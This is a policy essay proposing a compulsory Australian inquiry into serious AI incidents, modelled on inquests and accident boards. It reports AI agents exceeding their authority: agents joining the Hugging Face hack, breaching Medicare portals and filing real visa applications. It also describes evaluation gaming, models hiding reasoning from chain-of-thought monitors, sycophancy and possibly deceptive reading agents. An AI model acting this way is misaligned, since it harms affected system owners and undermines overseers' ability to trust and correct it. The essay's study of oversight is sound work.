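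The number of runs also matters. If the instruction made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 80 such experiments, so the investigator has good reason to suspect the instruction. The size of its effect is much less certain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the excess share runs from about 26% to 96%, and a figure near the bottom of that range would not make the instruction the probable cause. Ten times as many runs with the same rates would narrow the interval to about 73% to 90%. Extra runs of a short conversation usually cost little, so the investigator would have little excuse for stopping at 400.

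The instruction might also prevent some dangerous answers while causing others. The overall difference would then understate the harm, and 83% would be a minimum instead of an exact probability.

The excess share also does not measure blame. If the investigator kept the instruction but replaced the out-of-date leaflet, and the rate again fell to 0.5%, the leaflet would also have an excess share of 83%. The two shares would add up to more than 100% because most of the dangerous answers needed both faults. The calculation also covers only the assistant's answer. Whether the dose killed the customer is a separate medical question, which may be as uncertain as it was in Veronica Nelson's case.

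A test environment can mislead even a careful investigator. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, describes "evaluation gaming", in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. If the pharmacy's assistant were more cautious in tests than with real customers, both measured rates would be too low. The excess share could be too high or too low, depending on which rate had fallen more. Using real messages and working copies of the tools should make the test harder to recognise, but an investigator could not rule out that the assistant had recognised it.

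Causes in a model's training are harder to test because nobody can remove them by deleting a sentence. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected that several changes that each looked beneficial had together caused the problem. Testing each change separately might not have revealed the combined effect.

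The most direct test is to retrain the model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR thinks such "ablation tests" would help with the most thorough investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But they could be very expensive for a large model, and only the developer is likely to have the data and computers to run them.

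### What written reasoning and internals can show

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can give an investigator a possible explanation to test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring it as a promising way to detect an intention to misbehave, but warns that this would miss some cases and might not remain reliable. Chains of thought were useful after the Hugging Face hack because they showed that the agents had recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

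But the text may not reflect the process that produced an answer, and newer models can do more without it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found in its tests that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because they were told to do this, the result does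 not show how often they do it in ordinary use.

Given these findings, if the pharmacy assistant's reasoning never mentioned the instruction to state a dose directly, an investigator would have only weak evidence that the instruction didn't cause the answer. The comparison of 400 runs would be more convincing because it measures the instruction's effect on what the assistant does.

The problem will probably get worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can also reason better without writing down their steps. Later stages of training can give models more control over what they write. The researchers called their two indirect measures imperfect, but they expected models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

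Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model while it works. Taylor reports that some products are starting to use simple tools for detecting particular patterns, while more advanced methods are still too immature for most safety-critical work. A pattern-detecting tool might show that the pharmacy's assistant had registered the customer's kidney disease, but not necessarily why it then recommended the normal dose.

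Even a developer with all its records may be unsure of the cause, as OpenAI was when GPT-4o became too flattering. An outside investigator with the same access might do no better and would then need to make something like a coroner's open finding. The finding would still be useful if it listed the explanations the evidence had ruled out.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how much outsiders can learn when a company invites them in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in July and August 2026. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

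OpenAI's choice of which transcripts to share made a large difference to METR's findings. It first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a second, overlapping set of 1,196. This set covered almost all the activity on the main message board, and METR substantially revised its report. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but if it had refused, the published report would have been based on the smaller set.

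In July METR had said that a full investigation would include transcripts, interviews, running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI it could not run the main model or search that model's training data. OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model after the incident. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but it prevented METR from trying to reproduce the agents' behaviour under different conditions.

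OpenAI and METR had also agreed that the investigators would not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards had worked, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR could therefore establish much of what the agents had done and the reasons they had written down, but not the underlying cause.

Many transcripts were also so long that the team had to use AI agents to read them. It chose GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the hack. The reading agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that the reading agents had lied. A model from another developer would have been safer, though OpenAI might not have allowed one to read its confidential transcripts.

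### Assessors inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began a longer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is giving the team access similar to an employee's because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

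The arrangement has a broader purpose than the one METR had with OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

| | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access to assess risks | Seven questions about one incident, covering dates that OpenAI set |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the outline of the scope and terms |
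| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | METR published its own report, with some edits after feedback from OpenAI |

Anthropic's lack of a veto is valuable, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) gives it particular prominence. But a company can keep a great deal from the public without a veto.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, much as OpenAI could in the Hugging Face investigation. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose the removals, and it published a table of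 the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which is much better than not being told, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of what that evidence means. Anthropic's reason for secrecy was plausible in an assessment of its research methods. It would be less persuasive after a death if the missing evidence were a test result showing that staff had known of the danger.

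Assessors inside a company also have a different job from accident investigators. They mainly examine risks across the company, and may never look closely at one customer's death.

### Access by contract and the power to compel

Investigators can get access quickly when the developer agrees to it. METR's team arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the last events it was examining, whereas a coroner may wait months for a brief of evidence. A New South Wales coroner might also be unable to force a Californian company to provide anything. OpenAI's staff explained unfamiliar data to investigators who already understood AI agents, and the company supplied new material during the investigation.

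The weakness is that the company can refuse. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it, and objected to the close social ties between METR's staff and people at AI companies. Anthropic's October terms partly answered this criticism by ruling out a veto. But METR's team still works there because Anthropic agreed to it, and if the team leaves, no law requires the company to replace it.

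This dependence can affect a report even when the company behaves well. METR acknowledged that while investigating the Hugging Face hack, it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. It said this worry had influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. A coroner does not have to worry that criticism will prevent future inquests, because a prison cannot decline one.

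A power to compel evidence also covers people who have not agreed to cooperate. After the pharmacy customer's death, an investigator might need to question the pharmacy's manager, a former engineer at the developer and the supplier of a safety filter. A contract with the developer would not oblige any of them to answer. With legal powers, the investigator could also choose which transcripts to examine, order a company to keep a model available for testing, and seek a penalty for a false answer.

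An investigator with the power to compel records still needs to know what to ask for. A subpoena for "all relevant records" might produce millions of files, while a narrow one might miss the test that mattered. Assessors who already worked inside the company could tell the investigator which records existed and which to request, but they could do so freely only if the law protected them when their contract required silence.

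## A compulsory AI inquiry modelled on the inquest

A compulsory inquiry into serious AI incidents would ideally combine the speed of METR's investigation at OpenAI with a coroner's independence.

### Five points of comparison

Existing inquiries differ in what starts them, who runs them, what evidence they can compel, what they publish and whether anyone follows up the results.

| Inquiry | Trigger | Independence | Power to compel | Public findings | Follow-up |
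|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian inquest into a death in custody | Automatic, with exceptions | Judicial officer, but police usually gather the evidence | Documents and answers, with little reach overseas | Yes | Agencies usually reply, but independent checks are rare |
| Inquest into Molly Russell's death | Automatic | Judicial officer | Strong in England, doubtful in the United States | Yes | Companies had 56 days to reply |
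| NTSB investigation of the Uber crash | The board's choice | Federal agency, with Uber's engineers taking part | Documents and testimony | Yes, with a file of evidence | Non-binding recommendations |
| Quinn Emanuel's review of Cruise | The company's choice | Law firm hired by Cruise | None | Yes | None required |
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack | The company's invitation | Unpaid outsiders, within limits OpenAI agreed | None | Yes, subject to redaction | None required |

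The inquest has the best trigger, because a prison or minister generally cannot prevent an inquest from being held. Its main weaknesses are that police may gather the evidence about their own colleagues before the hearing, and agencies may be slow to act on the recommendations afterwards.

The NTSB worked faster and in more technical detail, but it could have chosen not to investigate. The Australian government's review of the Medicare breach lacked independence because Services Australia helped to review its own lapse, and the findings stayed secret.

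### Who has proposed an AI investigation body

Most proposals for investigating AI incidents use accident boards as their model. The idea dates back to at least June 2023, when writers at OODA Loop (2023), a technology analysis site, were surprised that review boards like the NTSB had attracted so little attention in debates about AI regulation.

By September 2026 the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, was recommending the same model. According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he told a conference that some accidents were unavoidable and the industry should learn from each one, as aviation does. He named the NTSB and the US aviation regulator as examples to copy. His reported remarks did not address who could force a company to open its records.

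Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, had called for a new federal investigative agency. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published later by the research organisation GovAI, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training or internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had done so. These proposals cover most of what an inquest does, but the brief's seven recommendations do not include a public hearing or a role for the people harmed.

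*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a narrower but more forceful system. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A developer would have to tell a government agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could test the model, examine some of its internal workings and read the relevant documents. It could then order all relevant developers to improve their safety procedures, which neither a coroner nor the NTSB can do. But the proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal.

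A framework proposed in Utah would instead rely on a pledge by companies in the state's testing programme to publish investigation findings, much as the NTSB does, according to StateScoop.

The response to the Hugging Face hack shows why an automatic inquiry might be useful. On 31 July, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked Congress to investigate. Ten days later, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent security failures. On 2 September, Rep. Casar's office (2026) said that the replies were inadequate and that OpenAI had not released the logs. His follow-up letter listed the information still missing, including how many times in the past year OpenAI's internal models had exceeded their authority.

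The following week, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter citing press reports that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside review and limited it to one week of data. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported that a Senate subcommittee was investigating. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

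All this activity was healthy, but OpenAI faced several overlapping sets of questions, and nobody asking them had a duty to publish a full account. Casar's list resembles the one counsel assisting would prepare for an inquest. Unlike Casar, a coroner could have ordered the company to answer, at least if it was within the coroner's jurisdiction.

### A trigger that does not depend on the cause

The model inquiry described here is designed for Australia and combines the parts of existing inquiries that work best. No government has proposed it, and Australia has few existing provisions to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 45 relevant provisions in Australia, only two of them on reporting serious incidents.

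The trigger for an inquiry is the hardest part to design. An officer who finds a body in a cell knows at once that the death happened in custody, but it takes an inquiry to find out whether an AI system caused a death. Requiring evidence of the cause before an inquiry can begin would let the developer block it.

Even an honest developer may misunderstand an incident at first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company initially saw the hack as mainly a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A law that applied only to misaligned behaviour might not have covered the hack in the first few weeks, when evidence was easiest to preserve.

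A list of harms can also leave out important cases. Herbosch explains in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU definition includes serious harm to property, but that "property" seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, the hack would not count, because it damaged nothing physical. The European Commission has tried to get around this problem in its guidelines. According to GovAI, California officials said the hack did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

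Ortega avoids the problem of cause by asking developers to write a "national security case" explaining why a model is safe before they release it. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody. This is a clever way to include near misses, but because developers write the claims themselves, a company that promised very little would have fewer incidents to report.

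It would be safer to trigger an inquiry using facts that an outsider can check within days. The model inquiry has four triggers, each with its own automatic response.

| Fact that starts the process | Automatic response | A case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts on someone else's computer system without permission | The developer reports it and preserves the records | Anthropic's visa applications |
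| The agent also gets past access controls or changes data | Investigators publish written findings | The Medicare breach |
| Someone dies or is gravely injured while a listed system is in control, or an agent interrupts an essential service | Public hearing | The Uber and Cruise crashes |
| Someone dies by their own hand within seven days of discussing it with a chatbot | The developer preserves the conversations for the state coroner, who can ask for a public hearing | The death of Luca Cella Walker |

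The first trigger has to be broad because a trivial incident may reveal a serious weakness. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also includes events that could have caused harm. But most such events do not deserve a hearing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real website and eventually filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed. A short report and a duty to keep the records would be enough for an incident like this.

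To define what triggers a hearing, parliament would keep a list of systems that can physically injure people, such as driverless vehicles and medical pumps that set their own doses. An investigator can usually tell from the time of an accident whether the system was in control. The rule should also cover the minute before the accident, so that a developer can't avoid a hearing because its software handed control back to the driver one second before the crash.

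"In control" means little when a system only gives advice. For an online pharmacy's assistant, the law could instead cover any death within seven days of the assistant recommending a dose. This would include some unrelated deaths. The inquiry could close such a case without a hearing, but only after an independent pathologist had ruled out the medicine and the inquiry had published the reason. Victoria's exception for natural causes shows why the grounds for closing a case early need to be narrow.

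Deaths after chatbot use are harder still, because many people confide in chatbots, and a conversation shortly before a death does not show that the chatbot contributed to it. The chatbot may have given good advice that the person ignored. An automatic public hearing could also expose a family's private life for no good reason. Preserving the conversations does much less harm, so it can be automatic while the coroner decides what else to do.

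These triggers all depend on someone noticing the event, which Services Australia failed to do. Developers would therefore need a separate duty to search their agents' records regularly, with a penalty if they don't.

### How many cases there would be

Australia had 147 deaths in custody in 2025–26, and its coroners already struggle to deal with them promptly. AI incidents could be far more numerous. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered only the incidents OpenAI chose to describe publicly that week. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter (2026), citing Axios. Twenty thousand episodes would be about 136 times the number of deaths in custody in Australia in 2025–26.

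Most of those episodes would not reach an Australian inquiry, because they happened all over the world and many probably involved no outside system. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agents accessed data from five or six Australian government sites, and investigating each site's case separately would be wasteful.

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem. The inquiry could group incidents that involve the same model and happen within three months of each other, then separate them if the evidence shows different faults. It could not group them by cause at first, because nobody would yet know the cause. OpenAI's known Australian breaches might then count as only one or two cases. Australia might have a few dozen cases in the first year, most of them ending in written findings, but this is a guess because developers have only recently begun to search their records.

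The number of cases could grow quickly. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. If the inquiry became overloaded, parliament should raise the thresholds openly. Letting the inquiry choose its cases would bring back the discretion that an automatic trigger is meant to remove.

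### How far the custody argument applies

A prison locks people in and decides when they can see a nurse. It owes them care because it has taken away much of their ability to look after themselves. It also exercises public power, so the public is entitled to know how it used that power. An AI developer usually has no comparable control over users, and the pharmacy's customer, for example, could have closed the chat and called a doctor.

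The developer, like the prison, controls the evidence. This is a good reason to make it keep records and hand them over, because otherwise the company under scrutiny decides what everyone else can learn. It is a weaker reason for an automatic public hearing. Carmakers and drug companies also hold records about products that kill people, and the law often lets a regulator or court decide whether to examine them.

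But some automatic inquiries have nothing to do with detention. Queensland requires an inquest into every reportable death related to mining, and the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes a duty to investigate every civil aviation accident. Miners and airline passengers can choose not to enter a mine or board an aircraft, but they cannot inspect the mine's roof or the aircraft's maintenance records, and a fault that kills one of them may soon kill others. This reasoning applies well to driverless cars, since thousands of them may run the same software.

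The case for an automatic hearing is strongest when the person harmed never chose to use the system, as with Elaine Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in Uber's test. The case is weakest when an adult chooses to talk to a chatbot at home, because the company controls the replies but not the person's illness, relationships or other sources of help. Cases involving children fall somewhere in between, since children may be less able to recognise bad advice or stop using the product.

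The custody argument applies in full when a government uses AI on people it detains. Suppose a New South Wales prison used software to watch its cell cameras, and the software missed a prisoner's fatal seizure. Existing law would require an inquest, and the coroner could examine the software as part of the manner of death. The coroner would have difficulty getting evidence from the developer and finding someone who could interpret it.

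The comparison with custody therefore justifies compulsory evidence for all serious AI incidents, but automatic public hearings for only some of them. The danger to other people has to justify automatic hearings into the remaining incidents.

### Evidence, hearings and replies

A commissioner with a judge's experience would run the inquiry with permanent technical staff and counsel assisting. The commissioner would have a fixed term and a separate budget, and would not report to the department that tries to attract AI investment. Former employees of a developer could join the staff but could not work on cases involving that developer for several years.

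| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The duty to preserve evidence takes effect |
| Within 14 days | Investigators get access to the system and its records |
| Within 30 days | The commissioner warns other users if they may be in danger |
| Within 12 months | The commissioner publishes findings |
| 56 days after the findings | Companies and agencies reply |
| One year after the replies | The commissioner publishes a check on what has changed |

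The duty to preserve evidence should start when the event occurs, without waiting for an order. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for the most capable models is already based on the premise that people cannot reconstruct an incident only afterwards. The duty would cover the developer, the deployer and companies that supplied tools or safety filters. It would last until the commissioner lifted it, so investigators would not have to remember to renew it, as English coroners must.

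Deployers would notify the inquiry and the developer at the same time. EU law requires the deployer of a high-risk system to tell the developer first, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends changing this. Simultaneous notice would let the developer fix an urgent danger without giving it time with the evidence before the inquiry is told.

Investigators would choose which transcripts to read and which tests to run. They could work at the developer's offices or on secure government computers, with the developer's engineers available to explain the data. If the company had locked a dangerous model away, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face hack, it would have to give investigators access to it in an isolated environment. Investigators should avoid using the developer's own models to read the evidence.

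Witnesses would have to answer relevant questions. An engineer who might incriminate herself would receive a certificate that barred courts, regulators and employers anywhere in Australia from using her answer against her, unless she lied. Companies would not receive certificates. A New South Wales certificate does not bind courts in other states, but one issued under federal law could. The law should expressly cover disciplinary penalties, to avoid a repeat of the eight-month dispute in Kumanjayi Walker's inquest.

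Hearings would be public by default. The commissioner could close part of a hearing to protect private conversations, trade secrets or information that would help someone repeat an attack. The company would need to show what harm publication would cause. In the findings, the commissioner would then describe the kind of evidence withheld from the public, as METR did after Anthropic's redactions, and explain how much the conclusions relied on it.

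People who had been harmed, or their relatives, would see the evidence and question witnesses through a publicly funded lawyer. The lawyer could see secret evidence after promising not to disclose it. Although the lawyer could not then discuss everything with their clients, this would be better than excluding both. The owner of a breached computer system would have the same right to take part.

The findings would cover what happened, how the system contributed and which failures by people or organisations made the harm possible. The commissioner would use the coroner's standard of more likely than not and could make an open finding. Like a coroner, the commissioner could not decide guilt or liability. Recommendations would apply to any company that later took over the system or contract, and private companies would have to reply to them, as they must in England.

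A twelve-month deadline is ambitious, since the NTSB needed longer for the Uber crash and New South Wales coroners usually take longer still. A commissioner who missed it should have to publish the facts established so far. The 30-day warning matters more for safety than the date of the findings.

### Objections and replies

Many of the most important developers are in the United States, where an Australian commissioner could not enforce a subpoena. But Australia can decide who does business in its market. The government already plans to set national standards for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, and it could require them to preserve evidence, give investigators access and send informed witnesses. A company that refused could lose the right to sell its models to Australian customers.

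Such a condition would have limits. American law might still forbid a company to hand over some data, as Google said the law did after Leo Barber's death. A government might also be reluctant to ban a product that its own hospitals and departments relied on. For some systems, no company holds the logs. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models running on ordinary devices could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. Investigators of such an attack would have to rely on evidence from the affected computers.

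Australia's federal system creates a different difficulty, because coroners work under state and territory law. The federal parliament can make laws about foreign and trading corporations and about telecommunications, which would probably cover most developers. A federal inquiry should not replace the local coroner, who would still find the medical cause of a death and could use the inquiry's technical evidence. The two could sit together so that the family did not have to testify twice. Joint hearings would need matching state laws, and a dispute over jurisdiction could cause the kind of delay that Tammy Shipley's family experienced.

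Developers will also worry about trade secrets, with some justification. A competitor could learn a lot from details of how a company trains its models. Closed sessions and criminal penalties for leaks would reduce the risk. The public usually doesn't need the training details, so the commissioner could often publish the important findings, such as that a company skipped a safety test, without revealing them.

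Conflict with a criminal prosecution is a more serious problem, because compelled answers can complicate the case and publicity could influence a jury. The model inquiry would immediately preserve the evidence, test the system and issue safety warnings, but if charges were probable it would postpone public hearings and the questioning of likely defendants. Prosecutors would have six months to decide whether to lay charges. If a trial followed, the public account might still take years, and it is hard to see a fair way to avoid that delay.

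An inquiry could make companies less candid, for example by discouraging searches like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach. GovAI suggests testing a "safe harbour", a legal protection for companies that report early. In the model inquiry, regulators could not base a penalty on a prompt and honest report, but they could still use the underlying logs. US law similarly protects NTSB reports from use in damages claims. This protection needs to come with a power to check reports, because a company can leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did.

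Experts will be scarce even if the law requires an inquiry. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents requires deep technical knowledge and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. Ezell and colleagues want governments to build their own capacity to investigate causes, as they have in aviation and finance. At first the inquiry could employ a small permanent team and borrow specialists from universities or from developers not involved in the case. The Australian AI Safety Institute could also help, unless it had assessed the same model before release, because that assessment might have contributed to the harm.

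The inquiry would also be expensive, partly because of the computing it would need, as METR's investigation and OpenAI's search of its own records showed. According to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, sceptics warn that overly broad reporting mandates could raise compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits. A levy on large developers could pay for the inquiry, and the higher thresholds for written findings and hearings would limit the number of full investigations. The developer would pay for searches of its own records, conducted under investigators' supervision.

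Cost is a stronger objection because nobody has proved that inquests reduce deaths. An AI inquiry might produce sensible recommendations that companies ignore. Parliament could set it up for five years and require an independent review of whether its warnings and recommendations had changed anything. The yearly checks would give that review some of the evidence that Australia's inquests mostly lack.

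Finally, a coroner investigates deaths, but many AI harms involve none. The inquest model covers grave injuries, interrupted services and break-ins, but not slow or widespread harms, such as a lending system that unfairly rejects thousands of people. No single event triggers an inquiry into such harms, and they may be discovered only after someone studies the statistics. A regulator or royal commission is better suited to them.

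### Coroner's court, accident board or regulator

Coroners' courts already have much of what an AI inquiry would require. Their hearings are public, families can take part, and the law forbids them to decide guilt. But adding AI cases to their caseload would lengthen the queue, and most coroners would have to hire the same few experts. Coroners also cannot investigate an incident in which nobody died.

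An accident board would be better at the technical work. Its staff would see many incidents and could recognise when a fault in one company's system resembled an earlier fault in another's. They could also start work within days. The NTSB gives families information and other assistance, but not the right to question witnesses, which they have at an inquest.

Accident boards can also have trouble getting evidence, even from companies in their own country. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that Boeing had not supplied the names of workers involved despite repeated requests. Boeing replied that the request was recent and that it had now provided a full list (Fortune, 2024). A new AI board should expect similar disputes, since this one arose even though the NTSB had decades of experience and subpoena power.

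Companies must obey a regulator's orders. If a driverless car's software is dangerous, a recall will protect people sooner than a recommendation. But a regulator that had approved the system or overlooked earlier warnings would be investigating its own mistakes. Regulators also have to maintain a working relationship with the companies they supervise. The EU's AI Office has strong powers but no duty to investigate a death or publish what it finds.

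The best choice for Australia would probably be an accident board with a coroner's duty to hold public hearings. The board could build expertise and investigate incidents in which nobody died. Its commissioner and counsel assisting would question witnesses in public. The regulator planned for 2027 would remain separate, so that it could order urgent changes during an investigation and the board could criticise it afterwards. The Cyber Incident Review Board could not fill this role in its present form, because it cannot compel testimony and has no duty to review any incident.
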